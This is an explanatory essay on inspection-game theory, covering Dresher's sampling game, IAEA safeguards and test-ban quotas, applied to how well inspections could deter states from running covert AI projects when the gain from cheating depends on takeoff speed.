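# Inspection games and deterrence when the gain from covert AI development is uncertain

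## The inspection game and the detection probability that deters

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party has accepted a rule it might gain by secretly breaking, and another checks for violations, usually with too few people or instruments to check everything. Game theorists use such models to work out how likely detection must be before breaking the rule is no longer worthwhile. For an agreement between states to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), the question is how likely detection must be before a state prefers to keep the agreement, when nobody knows how much it would gain by cheating.

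Most of that uncertainty comes from takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff will be fast, lasting months, or slow, lasting years or more. A covert project is AI development that a state hides in breach of an agreement. Such a project may bring the state a modest head start if takeoff is slow, but if takeoff is fast it may bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or punish the state.

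The United States and China have no agreement of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses ways to check a stricter agreement. It suggests that monitoring published research might work against states that break the rules openly. For covert projects it lists cruder tools, including international search warrants, lie detection for high-risk researchers, and sting operations that offer researchers or chip owners a part in a fake secret project. An inspection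 game can help settle how well such tools would have to work.

### Where the model comes from

In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspections. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the first genuine inspection game in the open literature was probably the one in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the research institute RAND. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of items or events, such as the seismic events an inspector might want to examine under a nuclear test ban.

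*Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work that followed into phases. Until about 1968, researchers studied a test ban, relying on game theory and paying less attention to measurement errors. After the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the models also needed statistics, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants under the treaty by comparing the nuclear material that should be there with the material its inspectors can measure. From 1985 on, researchers studied treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, as well as what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. By the time the handbook survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) appeared, researchers were applying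 the same models to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In quality control, faults occur regardless of when or where the inspector looks, but in an inspection game the inspector faces an opponent. A state that means to cheat will look for the time and place where detection is least likely.

### The simplest game

The basic treaty model is in the work of Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. It has two players, an inspector and an inspected state. Complying serves as the baseline, with a payoff of 0, and the other payoffs count what the state gains or loses compared with complying:

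- 0 if the state complies;
- −L if it cheats and the inspector detects this in time for a penalty to apply;
- +G if it cheats and the inspector does not.

G is the state's gain from cheating and L is its penalty if detected. Both are positive, and without a gain from cheating there would be no need for inspections. The penalty covers everything the state loses through detection, such as sanctions or rivals restarting their own programmes.

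Now let p be the detection probability. A state that cheats receives −L with probability p and +G with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

(1 − p)·G − p·L.

Complying yields 0. Cheating therefore does not pay when

(1 − p)·G − p·L ≤ 0.

Multiplying out the bracket gives G − p·G − p·L ≤ 0, which is the same as G ≤ p·(G + L). Dividing by G + L, which is positive, leaves

p ≥ G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, p*. At exactly p* the state is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then complies.

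Avenhaus writes d for the gain, b for the penalty and β for the probability that the inspector fails to detect cheating, so p = 1 − β. His condition for compliance is β < 1/(1 + d/b). In terms of G, L and p, this is 1 − p < L/(G + L), which is the condition above except that it excludes equality.

The inspector gets 0 if the state complies, a loss if the inspector detects cheating, and a bigger loss if it misses cheating, so it prefers compliance even to successful detection. This simplest version leaves out false alarms, which complicate the analysis considerably, and inspection costs.

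If the detection probability p is fixed in advance, the calculation is hardly a game. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, makes this point about several famous early analyses of nuclear deterrence. Their decision-makers maximised an expected payoff against assumed probabilities, which mathematicians had known how to do for centuries. Game theory instead derives the probabilities from what each side wants. In an inspection game, that means asking why the inspector would choose to inspect often enough to deter.

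Avenhaus gives an everyday example in which the inspector's own interest interferes with deterrence. Munich's transport association sends inspectors to check tickets. An honest passenger pays the fare f, while a fare dodger pays nothing if no inspector comes and a fine b if one does. Here b is the whole fine, which is not quite what it meant in the treaty model. The gain G from dodging is f, and the penalty L is b − f, because the honest passenger pays f anyway. G/(G + L) is therefore f/b. With invented figures of 3 euros for the fare and 60 for the fine, the association would have to check one passenger in twenty to deter dodging.

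But checks cost money. If every passenger paid, the association would do better to send no inspectors, and then dodging would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, some passengers dodge, and their share equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. An inspector can avoid this outcome by commitment, which means announcing its inspection plan first in a way that the other side believes.

Avenhaus adds that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, but that the city treasurer still complained that the inspectors earned back only about half of what they cost. One explanation he offers is that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked. For those passengers, p was well below the share of passengers checked. In a treaty, likewise, p is the chance of catching a state that is trying to hide, which may be much lower than the share of sites that inspectors visit.

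### What the threshold does as the gain grows

The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The penalty is 9 in every row, and only the gain changes. The last column shows a cheating state's expected payoff if the detection probability is 50 percent.

| Gain (G) | Deterrence threshold (p*) | Expected payoff from cheating at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 = 10% | −4 |
| 9 | 9/18 = 50% | 0 |
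| 91 | 91/100 = 91% | +41 |

An inspector with a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating has five times the probability needed to deter it in the first row. In the last row, 50 percent is far too low, and cheating has a large expected gain. Someone who does not know which row is correct cannot tell whether a 50 percent chance is enough to deter cheating.

It can be more useful to turn the formula round and ask which gains a given inspector deters. Starting again from G ≤ p·(G + L) and collecting the terms with G gives G·(1 − p) ≤ p·L, and so

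G ≤ L·p/(1 − p).

A detection probability of 50 percent deters gains up to the size of the penalty, L. At 90 percent the limit is 9L, and at 99 percent it is 99L. With a penalty of 9, those limits are 81 and 891, so a detection probability of 90 percent is just too low to deter the gain of 91 in the table.

The largest gain that inspections can deter rises steeply as the detection probability p approaches certainty. Raising p from 50 to 90 percent increases that gain ninefold, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent increases it another elevenfold. This is a problem for inspectors, because the last undetected cases are presumably the best hidden. For any p short of certainty, some gain is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. Whether a decisive advantage in AI is that large depends on both p and the penalty.

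### Only the ratio matters

The threshold is r/(1 + r), where r is the ratio G/L of the gain to the penalty, so it stays the same if both double. Nobody needs to know what a secret AI lead is worth in money or in security, only how large it is relative to the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger find the same for the inspections over time that they analyse, in which the state's gain grows the longer its cheating goes unnoticed. There too, the ratio is all one has to know about the state's payoffs to tell whether it will comply. Someone still has to estimate the ratio, which is the hard part.

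Doubling the penalty therefore lowers the threshold exactly as much as halving the gain. The penalty could also be tied to the gain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) uses a model in which the penalty for a violator who gets caught is a fixed multiple of what the violation would have brought. In the simple game, this removes the gain from the formula. If the penalty is always nine times the gain, the threshold is 10 percent whether the gain is 1 or 91. That would be ideal for a treaty whose drafters do not know the gain. It is much harder to see how it would work for AI, since the other states would have to be able and willing to impose a penalty several times as bad as a decisive advantage is good.

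Making compliance more attractive also lowers the threshold, without any change to inspections or punishments. G and L are both measured relative to complying, so a rise in the value of complying lowers the gain and raises the penalty by the same amount. In the middle row of the table, the gain and the penalty are both 9. If the agreement becomes worth 3 more to a state that keeps it, the gain falls to 6, the penalty rises to 12, and the threshold falls from 50 to 33 percent.

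*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes an argument of this sort in response to the criticism that AI agreements would be unstable because each state has too great an incentive to defect and get ahead in the race. It argues that states would lose more by abandoning an agreement that greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, and that verification would lower the expected value of defecting by making it harder for a defector to build up a large lead. The paper grants that an agreement with verification may look less stable at first, since a state could defect from it suddenly, but concludes that it would likely be more stable. If this is right, verification both raises p and reduces G in the simple game, and a calculation that changes only p understates its effect.

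### What the model takes for granted

The formula assumes that the state weighs expected payoffs. In the first row of the table, a state that cheated at the threshold would go undetected nine times out of ten, but it complies because the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from succeeding. A leadership that considered only whether it would probably succeed would cheat. G and L are utilities, so they already include the state's attitude to risk. An analyst who estimates them from months of lead or percentages of national income has not measured that attitude, and the resulting threshold is reliable only to the extent that those figures approximate the state's utilities.

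A detection probability high enough to deter cheating can also be too low to catch most of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two AI powers and finds a threshold p* of about 32 percent, at which a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. An inspector who fears that the other side may misjudge its own interests therefore has reason to want p well above p*.

A state may not have a single set of payoffs, because its ministries, armed forces and companies want different things. O'Neill reports that the political scientist Christopher Achen worked out conditions under which a state acts as if it had a single utility function even though competing domestic groups determine what it does. O'Neill also objects to the common belief that game theory assumes coolly rational governments. Modellers have used domestic factions as players, and players who act from fear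 or anger. The modeller chooses the players and their motives, and the simple inspection game uses the simplest choice, a single state with steady preferences.

Diplomats have also complained that the analysts treat every state as a potential cheat, even after it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus answers that the assumption is not an accusation, because showing that complying is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by not complying.

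Avenhaus and Krieger write that in many applications one can estimate the payoffs only very roughly or not at all. This is the most serious difficulty for the AI case. Much of their work avoids the problem by assuming that the state will cheat and then looking for the inspection schedule that detects the cheating soonest. That schedule depends on technical quantities like the number of inspections and the chance that each one succeeds, and in many of their models it is still a sound choice if the state complies. An inspector can therefore often decide when and where to look without knowing G or L, but it cannot learn in this way whether its best schedule deters anyone.

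The IAEA faced a similar problem. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that, for one state, setting a required detection probability is equivalent to assuming a ratio of gain to penalty. This doesn't hold for several states with different incentives, because each has its own threshold. Some IAEA administrators still wanted a single figure, and the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". With AI, the difficulty arises even for one state, because its gain may be 1 or 91 depending on how fast takeoff is.

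## Test-ban inspections: when a state chooses its moment to cheat

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

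The number of inspections under discussion had been changing for years. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three in August 1960, in answer to an American suggestion of 20, and in November 1961 withdrew the idea of any inspections. In late 1962 the two sides disagreed about what the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Dean met the Soviet deputy foreign minister twice without an interpreter. Afterward, Soviet officials apparently thought Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow any, and the treaty that followed in August did not ban underground tests.

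Khrushchev objected that more than three inspections would amount to spying. In the simple inspection game, a state bears that intrusion whether it cheats or not, so the intrusion affects its willingness to sign but not its later incentive to cheat. That incentive depends on how well a few inspections can cover a year of ambiguous tremors. Dresher had published a way to work this out a year earlier.

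### A few inspections over many periods

In Dresher's game, an agreement lasts for n periods, each of which could represent one suspicious tremor, and the inspector has k inspections to spread over them. The state can cheat at most once, in any period it chooses, and it knows how many inspections the inspector has used. An inspection detects cheating with certainty, but only in the period when it takes place. The inspector gets +1 for catching the state, −1 if cheating goes undetected and 0 if the state never cheats. The state's payoffs are the same with the signs reversed.

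Write V(n, k) for the inspector's expected payoff with n periods to go and k inspections left. With no inspections left, the state can cheat safely, so V(n, 0) = −1. With at least as many inspections as periods, the inspector can be there every time, the state complies, and V(n, k) = 0. In all other cases, the next period either settles the game or leads to a smaller version of it:

| Inspector's payoff | State complies for now | State cheats now |
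|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | V(n − 1, k − 1) | +1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | V(n − 1, k) | −1 |

Suppose the inspector inspects with probability x. Its expected payoff is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 if the state cheats now, and x·V(n − 1, k − 1) + (1 − x)·V(n − 1, k) if the state complies for now. The state will do whichever is worse for the inspector, so the best x makes the two payoffs equal. Solving this recursion from the smallest games up gives the whole inspection plan.

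Take one inspection and two periods. If the inspector uses its visit in the first period and finds nothing, the second period is unguarded, and V(1, 0) = −1. If it waits, it can inspect in the second period, and V(1, 1) = 0. The equation is then

−x = 2x − 1,

which gives x = 1/3. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save its visit for the second, and the game is worth −1/3 to it. The state does equally well by cheating at once or by waiting. If it cheats at once, it succeeds two times in three and gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. If it waits, there is a one-in-three chance that the inspector will have used up its visit, leaving the state free to cheat.

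One inspection in two periods therefore reduces the state's expected gain from 1 to 1/3 but doesn't deter it. The same is true, to a smaller or larger degree, whenever there are fewer inspections than periods, because the inspector may run out. Von Stengel gives a general solution. If undetected cheating is worth 1 to the state and it loses L if the inspector catches it, its expected gain is

C(n − 1, k) ÷ [C(n, 0)·L^k + C(n, 1)·L^(k − 1) + … + C(n, k)],

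where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of n.

This lets us compare three inspections with seven. The numbers of suspicious tremors and the penalties below are invented for illustration. The last two columns show the state's expected gain, which would be 1 without inspections.

| Suspicious tremors | Inspections | Penalty equal to the gain | Penalty nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
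| 20 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

Increasing inspections from three to seven makes a big difference with 20 tremors and a heavy penalty, but only a small one with 100 tremors and a light penalty. In this example, an inspector with three visits would gain more from cutting the number of unexplained tremors from 100 to 20 than from getting four extra visits.

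Something similar may be true for AI. Daley describes a possible agreement in which a joint body compares records of chip use with chip inventories, and requests access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. If fewer innocent sites look suspicious, a given number of visits will be more effective.

### When cheating pays more later

In Dresher's game, the state gains the same amount no matter when it cheats. But a secret AI lead may be worth little today and a great deal once AI can automate AI research. The example below, again with invented payoffs, shows how this difference changes the inspector's plan.

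There are two periods and one inspection. Undetected cheating is worth G1 in the first period and G2 in the second, and the state loses 1 if the inspector catches it. Both sides know these figures. If the inspector inspects first with probability x, cheating in the first period brings the state (1 − x)·G1 − x. Waiting brings it x·G2, because it will cheat in the second period if the inspector has used its visit and comply if not. The two are equal when

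x = G1/(1 + G1 + G2).

If G1 and G2 are both 1, this probability is 1/3, as before. If G1 is 1 and G2 is 9, it is 1/11, so the inspector saves its visit for the second period, when the gain is higher, ten times out of eleven. If it always waited, a state that knew this would cheat in the first period and be sure of getting 1.

If the inspector loses whatever the state gains, as in Dresher's game, the state cheats in the first period with probability 9/11. It usually takes the small gain because the inspector will probably still have its visit when the large gain is available. The state gets the large gain of 9 in only about 2 percent of cases and the small gain of 1 in about 74 percent. The inspector catches it in about 7 percent, and in the remaining 17 percent it never cheats. The state's expected gain is 9/11, or about 0.82.

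In general the state's expected gain is G1·G2/(1 + G1 + G2), which stays below G1 however large G2 becomes. An inspector worried about a decisive advantage can therefore guard a huge gain in a known period with a single visit, provided that the visit always detects cheating. With a gain of 9 and a penalty of 1, the threshold G/(G+L) is 90 percent, so if a visit were any less reliable than that, the state would cheat even if it knew the inspector was coming. The inspector must also know when the gain is about to rise, because a state that learns this first can time its cheating accordingly.

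In von Stengel's recursive games, the state can cheat several times, and the reward for each success depends on whether it is the first, the second or a later one, whatever the date. For example, a state might steal nuclear material several times, with the theft that completes a bomb being the most valuable. If the inspector catches the state, the game ends, but the state keeps its earlier gains.

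Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best plan depends only on the number of periods left, the number of inspections left and the penalty relative to the reward. The plan is the same however many times the state intends to cheat and whatever each success is worth. The inspector can therefore follow it without knowing whether the state has already cheated undetected, as would usually be the case.

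He also proves that this works only if the penalty for each violation is a fixed multiple of its reward. If the penalty is instead the same for the first theft as for the one that completes the bomb, the best plan depends on how much the state has already stolen. A covert AI project might well resemble this kind of theft, with each stage worth little until the last.

### What the rate of cheating depends on

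In Dresher's model, the inspector and the state have directly opposed interests, and inspections are free. Once inspections cost money, the equilibrium rate of cheating can, surprisingly, be independent of the gain from cheating. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections in Munich, the share of passengers who dodge the fare depends on the cost of a check and on the fine, but not on the fare itself.

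This is because in equilibrium each side's behaviour has to leave the other indifferent. Passengers are indifferent when the expected fine equals the fare, which determines how often the transport association checks. The association is indifferent when the expected fine from a check equals its cost, which determines how many passengers dodge. In the earlier example, the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60. If a check costs 1.50 euros, also an invented figure, the association checks 5 percent of passengers, and 2.5 percent dodge. If the fare doubles to 6 euros, the association checks 10 percent, and 2.5 percent still dodge.

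The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to crime. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) summarises his conclusion that changing the penalty affects how often the authorities enforce the law but not the equilibrium crime rate. In Munich, a higher fine would reduce dodging, but only because the association collects the money, which makes checks more worthwhile.

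The same logic applies to a treaty, up to a point. Suppose, using invented payoffs throughout, that an inspection always detects cheating and lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, while catching a violation gives the inspector 20 more than missing it. An inspection is then worthwhile if the chance that the state is cheating exceeds 1 in 20, so the state cheats 5 percent of the time in equilibrium. Suppose also that the penalty is 9 and that the inspector has enough staff to inspect at most 80 percent of the time.

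| Gain (G) | Inspection rate needed to deter | Actual inspection rate | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 91 | 91% | 80% (the maximum) | 100% |

When the gain rises from 1 to 9, the inspector inspects five times as often and the state cheats no more than before. When it rises to 91, the inspector reaches its limit. Cheating now brings the state 0.2 × 91 − 0.8 × 9 = 11 on average, so it always cheats. Anyone watching only the rate of cheating would get no warning, because the rate stays flat until the inspector reaches its limit and then jumps.

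The inspector's loss from missing a violation may also vary, since a covert AI lead that is worth more to the state that gets it probably does more harm to the others. Kolokoltsov and colleagues use a version of the game in which this loss equals the violator's profit. In that version, a larger profit lowers the equilibrium rate of violations, because the inspector needs less suspicion to justify a visit. This result also holds only while the inspector can still inspect more often.

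Among train passengers, a cheating rate of 5 percent means that 5 percent of them dodge the fare. Its meaning for a single state is less obvious, but it is perhaps better to think of it as the probability of cheating that the inspector must assign for a visit to be just worthwhile.

When inspections are less reliable, the inspector must inspect more often, so its capacity runs out sooner. The detection probability is the inspection rate times the chance that a visit detects cheating, and it must reach G/(G+L) to deter. If the gain G and the penalty L are both 9, it must reach 50 percent. An inspector whose visits detect cheating 60 percent of the time must then inspect 83 percent of the time. If better instruments raise that detection rate to 90 percent, it needs to inspect only 56 percent of the time. If the detection rate per visit is below 50 percent, even constant inspection doesn't deter.

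Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several paradoxes of this kind, including that countries will use better verification technology less often. In the example, better instruments also reduce cheating, from about 8 percent to under 6 percent. A small number of inspections can therefore reflect good instruments, and the quota that negotiators argued over in 1963 was by itself a poor measure of how well a treaty would deter cheating.

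### Announcing the plan first

Cheating persists in these equilibria for the same reason as in Munich, which is that the inspector would save money by staying away if everyone complied. This temptation no longer matters when the inspector commits to an announced plan, because the state responds to the plan itself.

In the 1960s, the mathematician Michael Maschler worked out how commitment affects a test ban. In von Stengel's account, a "roulette wheel" or other random device determines whether to inspect in each period, with a probability that the state can verify.

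Maschler found that the inspector should announce essentially the same inspection probabilities it would have used anyway. The state's expected payoff stays the same, but it now complies for certain as long as the inspector has inspections left. At these probabilities the state is indifferent between complying and cheating, but the inspector could give it a definite reason to comply by raising the probability of inspection very slightly, with almost no loss to the inspector.

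The benefit of commitment goes to the inspector. As in the simple game, the inspector loses something even when it detects cheating. In the game with one inspection and two periods, suppose that the inspector's payoff is −0.5 for a detected violation, an invented figure, and still −1 for an undetected one. Without commitment, the state cheats in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2/3. With commitment, the state complies in the first period, and the inspector's expected payoff is −1/3, because it loses only when the random draw puts the inspection in the first period, leaving the second uninspected.

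So commitment stops cheating only until the inspections run out. The table of tremors gives the probability that a committed inspector will run out of inspections before the last tremor. With 20 tremors, three inspections and a penalty nine times the gain, that probability is 19 percent. When the inspections do run out early, the state cheats without risk. As a possible extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections, using a public random device, instead of a fixed number. The inspector would then never run out of visits. If the frequency were at least G/(G+L) and visits always detected cheating, the state could never expect to gain by cheating.

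A long-lived inspector may not need to commit to a probability of inspection in advance. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models one such inspector facing a population of would-be criminals who are short-sighted and imperfectly rational. He shows that if the inspector looks ahead, it obtains the same payoff as if it could commit. Because it considers how today's inspections will affect later offending, it has a reason to keep inspecting when offences are rare.

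This is encouraging for a permanent inspectorate, but a treaty partner differs from Andreozzi's population of criminals because it is a single state that can plan as far ahead as the inspector. It could comply for years, let the inspector grow confident, and cheat once, when the gain is largest.

### Do people behave as the equilibrium predicts?

The theory predicts that people's cheating depends on the inspector's payoffs, not on their own. People may instead show an own-payoff effect, doing more of whatever has become more rewarding for them. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines and bonuses in the laboratory, which helps to distinguish the two explanations.

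Social Science Space (2011) describes an experiment in which more than 100 volunteers, paired at random, played employers and workers over multiple rounds. In each round, the worker chose high or low effort while the employer chose whether to inspect.

Under both accounts, fines for shirking should reduce it. A fine makes shirking less attractive to the worker, and if the employer keeps the money, it also makes inspecting more attractive. Bonuses for workers found working hard are more informative because the two accounts predict opposite effects. An own-payoff effect would make workers try harder, but in equilibrium they should shirk more. The employer pays the bonus, which makes inspections more expensive, so it takes more shirking to make them worthwhile.

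Fines deterred shirking. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues report in the research briefing *Bankers, beware* that bonuses did not encourage people to work harder, and that the joint earnings of employers and workers were 19 percent higher with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from the fines, while workers earned less than they did without them. The result for bonuses counts against the simple idea that people respond only to their own rewards. It partly supports the equilibrium prediction that bonuses would make people work less.

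Fines and bonuses change what happens to a worker after an inspection, but not what a worker gains by shirking undetected. That gain differs between a slow takeoff and a fast one, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a state with much more to gain would cheat no more often than before.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a model that Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 to explain why many people obey regulations even though inspections are rare. Participants moved between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them complying before. This gave participants with a good record a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine. Compliance did change with the incentives, but less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple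 model of imperfectly rational choice could explain the difference.

If governments behave in the same way, an inspector just above the deterrence threshold should expect some cheating, and one just below it would still prevent some. Governments might follow the theory more closely than volunteers do, because they have analysts to do the calculation. But volunteers can learn over many rounds of play, while a government might decide only once whether to start a covert project.

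## Nuclear safeguards: false alarms and detection in time

Unlike the inspector in Dresher's model, real inspectors sometimes accuse an innocent state, because their instruments are imperfect. The IAEA uses the term "material unaccounted for" for the difference between the amount of nuclear material on a plant's books and the amount found at a stocktaking. Because of measurement errors, this difference is rarely exactly zero, even at an honest plant. The inspector must decide how large a shortfall to treat as a sign of diversion, the agency's word for taking material out of peaceful use. With any threshold, the inspector will raise some false alarms and miss some real diversions.

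### How false alarms change the threshold

Let α be the probability of a false alarm when the state complies, and let A be what a false alarm costs the state, for example through embarrassment and interrupted production. A is smaller than the penalty L. Complying now brings the state −α·A on average instead of 0, while cheating still brings (1 − p)·G − p·L. Cheating therefore does not pay when

(1 − p)·G − p·L ≤ −α·A.

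Collecting the terms with p gives p·(G + L) ≥ G + α·A, and so

p ≥ (G + α·A)/(G + L).

Avenhaus derives the same condition, stated in terms of the probability of missing a violation. False alarms raise the threshold because a state that may be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating. In an example with invented payoffs, G and L are both 9, a false alarm lowers the state's payoff by 3, and α is 10 percent. The threshold is then 51.7 percent (9.3/18) instead of 50 percent. The effect is larger when the gain is small. If G is 1 and α is 30 percent, with the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 percent.

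False alarms also matter because the inspector cannot choose α and p separately. Suppose that measurement errors follow a bell curve and that a cheating state diverts an amount equal to two standard deviations of those errors. An inspector who raises the alarm at any shortfall above two standard deviations will accuse an honest state 2.3 percent of the time and catch a cheating one 50 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation raises these figures to 16 and 84 percent.

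The next table shows the lowest false-alarm probability that deters, calculated from this bell curve. The payoffs are again invented, with a penalty of 9 and a false-alarm cost of 3.

| Gain (G) | Lowest false-alarm probability that deters | Detection probability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 91 | 27% | 92% |

To deter cheating when the gain is 91, the inspector has to accept a false-alarm probability of more than 25 percent. If measurement errors were half as large, about 0.4 percent would be enough. But an inspector with the original instruments who does not know whether the gain is 9 or 91 also does not know how many false alarms to impose on honest states.

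### Why the inspector has to commit

In the simplest treaty model, the state complies if p is high enough, because inspections are free and the inspector has no reason to stop. But false alarms harm the inspector too, so it has a reason to stop if it is sure that the state complies, since inspecting can then only produce false alarms. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, for much the same reason as in Munich, where the cost of ticket checks gives the inspector a reason to stop.

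In equilibrium, each side again leaves the other indifferent. Avenhaus finds that the odds of cheating (the probability of cheating divided by that of complying) are then

(α × the inspector's loss from a false alarm) ÷ (p × what the inspector gains by catching a violation instead of missing it).

If the inspector raises the alarm at one standard deviation, loses 1 from a false alarm, and gains 10 more from catching a violation than from missing one, the state cheats just under 2 percent of the time. As before, the state's own gain from cheating does not appear in the formula.

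Avenhaus restores compliance by changing the rules so that the inspector always inspects and chooses only the false-alarm probability, which it announces credibly. The state cheats if this probability is below the value at which it is indifferent between cheating and complying, and otherwise complies. Raising the probability above that value would only bring more false alarms, so the inspector sets it at exactly the indifference value, shown in the middle column of the table.

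The IAEA does fix its false-alarm probability before it runs its tests, but for a different reason. According to the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, it does so to minimise the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. The glossary gives 1 percent as an example. In the illustration above, a false-alarm probability of 1 percent goes with a detection probability of 37 percent, which is enough to deter a violation that gains up to about 5 when the penalty is 9.

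### When the gain grows with the delay

The formula so far treats cheating as either detected or not, but the time detection takes also matters. Avenhaus considers a plant that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year. This examination always reveals any earlier cheating, so extra visits during the year, called interim inspections, can only shorten the time to detection.

Let G now be the value of a full year of undetected cheating, and suppose the gain grows steadily over the year. A state caught after a fraction t of the year keeps what it has gained and pays the penalty L, so its payoff is G·t − L. If L is larger than G, the state complies even without interim inspections.

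Suppose that L is smaller and that the inspector makes one interim visit, which the state can see and which detects earlier cheating with probability p. We can leave out false alarms for simplicity. If the visit takes place at time t, a state that starts cheating at the beginning of the year can expect to go undetected for p·t + (1 − p) of the year. A state that starts just after the visit goes undetected for 1 − t. The inspector's best date makes the two equal:

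p·t + 1 − p = 1 − t, so t = p/(1 + p).

The expected delay is then 1/(1 + p). A perfectly reliable visit should come in the middle of the year, which limits the expected delay to six months. If the visit detects cheating only half the time, it should come after four months, and the expected delay is eight months. The state complies if L is at least G/(1 + p), so a single perfect visit doubles the largest gain at which a given penalty deters cheating.

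Avenhaus and Krieger show that perfectly reliable visits should be evenly spaced, and that k visits a year reduce the expected detection delay to 1/(k + 1) of the year, so they deter gains up to k + 1 times the penalty. With an invented penalty of 9, deterring a gain of 91 takes ten visits a year.

The inspector can do better if the state does not see the inspections, as may be the case with remote instruments. The inspector should then choose a random moment in the first 63 percent of the year, with later moments more likely than earlier ones. No matter when the state starts cheating in that period, it can expect to go undetected for about four and a half months (37 percent of the year) instead of six. Avenhaus was surprised that the best inspection date could change from fixed to random because of what the state learns. He concluded that even someone who has studied many inspection problems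 can hardly predict the answer to a slightly different one.

If the penalty is large enough to deter, the inspector can choose from a range of dates. For a visible visit that detects cheating 90 percent of the time and a penalty equal to 60 percent of G, any date between 40 and 56 percent of the way through the year deters cheating. Avenhaus notes that the best date against a state determined to cheat always lies inside this range, so that date is a safe choice whether or not the state can be deterred.

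Avenhaus and Krieger apply a version of this model to stores of spent reactor fuel in Europe, which the IAEA inspects together with the European Atomic Energy Community. A store holds 80 to 190 sealed casks, and breaking the seal on one gives access to enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors can visit every three months and check everything at the end of the year. Checking a seal takes about five minutes.

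In the model, inspectors of a store with 100 casks would need to make one visit and check 84 seals, two visits with 50 seals each, or three visits with 46 each for an expected detection time of six months. The single visit requires the fewest checks in total, but it would take seven hours, and a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for seals. Even 46 seals would take nearly four hours. The model is useful here because it shows inspectors exactly which requirement they cannot meet, and none of these figures depends on how much the state wants a bomb.

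### Critical time

The gain from diverting plutonium is unlikely to grow steadily, because a state halfway to a bomb has gained little, and once it has the bomb, detection may come too late to matter. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models this with a "critical time", the longest an inspector can take to detect cheating if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. The inspector makes a fixed number of visits during a longer period, and the state cheats at most once. If a visit detects the cheating within the critical time, the state incurs the penalty. If detection comes later, the state gets the full gain, as if it had never been caught.

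Avenhaus and Krieger trace both kinds of model to the same IAEA document, whose goals are "timely detection" of diversion and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The first phrase leads to models with a critical time, and the second to games in which every day of delay matters.

In a simplified version of the critical-time game, without false alarms, deterrence depends heavily on the length of the critical time. Suppose the inspector makes 12 perfectly reliable visits a year, at times the state cannot observe. If the critical time is a month or more, the inspector can cover the whole year. If it is one week, the state has 52 periods in which it might cheat, and the inspector's best strategy is to choose 12 of them at random. The detection probability is then 12/52, or 23 percent, which deters cheating only if the gain is less than 0.3 times the penalty.

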